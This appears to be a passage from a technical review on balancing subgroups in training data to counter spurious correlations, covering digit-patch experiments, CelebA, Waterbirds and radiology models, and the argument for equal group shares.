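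The third case added a second misleading attribute to the digits, a green cross whose position correlated with the class. After balancing for the coloured patch alone, average accuracy was 64.7 percent and worst-group accuracy was 55.5 percent. As in the X-ray experiments on balancing the wrong attribute, the groups did not account for every attribute that misled the model.

In the fourth case, the patch had one colour when class and domain were both 0 and another colour otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, class and domain are independent, but the colour still helps predict the class. Every example with the first colour is in class 0, and two thirds of those with the second are in class 1. A model that used only the colour would be wrong about every example with class 0 and domain 1. In the experiment, worst-group accuracy after balancing was zero.

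Balancing may fall short on CelebA for similar reasons. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on a balanced subset of 4,096 portraits. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4 to 67.4 percent but remained below the average accuracy of 83.9 percent. Pretraining narrowed this gap but did not close it. They suspect another confounding attribute, although no single attribute they checked showed a strong pattern. The balanced test set of 400 portraits has only about 100 per group, so sampling error accounts for some of the gap.

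Shares also matter little when the subgroups have similar features, as Alloula and colleagues found in their study of fine-tuning with different subgroup shares. For a retrained last layer, their bound on the effect of changing the shares is

|change in subgroup accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

where ε is the largest total variation distance between the subgroups' feature distributions within a class. With two large radiology models, balancing the X-ray view or procedure raised mean subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, but balancing gender or race had little effect. The views and procedures were further apart in the models' features. Measuring this distance before collecting data can therefore help identify which attributes are worth balancing, though it does not give the best shares.

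### The case for keeping equal shares

Equal shares require no estimate of how hard each group is. In the threshold example, moving from 5 percent waterbirds to equal shares achieves 84 percent of the possible reduction in worst-group error. Overestimating the difficulty of waterbirds and moving to 80 percent gives a higher worst-group error than equal shares.

Developers also rarely have enough validation data to find better shares. The CelebA validation set, for example, has only 182 blond men, so it would be hard to detect differences as small as those between equal shares and the best mixes on Waterbirds. GSR avoids a search over group shares, but it needs a labelled target set and several additional settings. It also did no better than exactly equal shares on Waterbirds and CelebA.

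There is a stronger case for departing from equal shares in two situations. The first is when a gap between groups persists after balancing, provided that putting more weight on the worst group reduces its error. The second is when a group is so small that equal shares would require discarding most of the data or repeating a few images hundreds of times. Equalizing the classes and giving each the same mix of domains would still remove the correlation between class and domain, while keeping more distinct examples.
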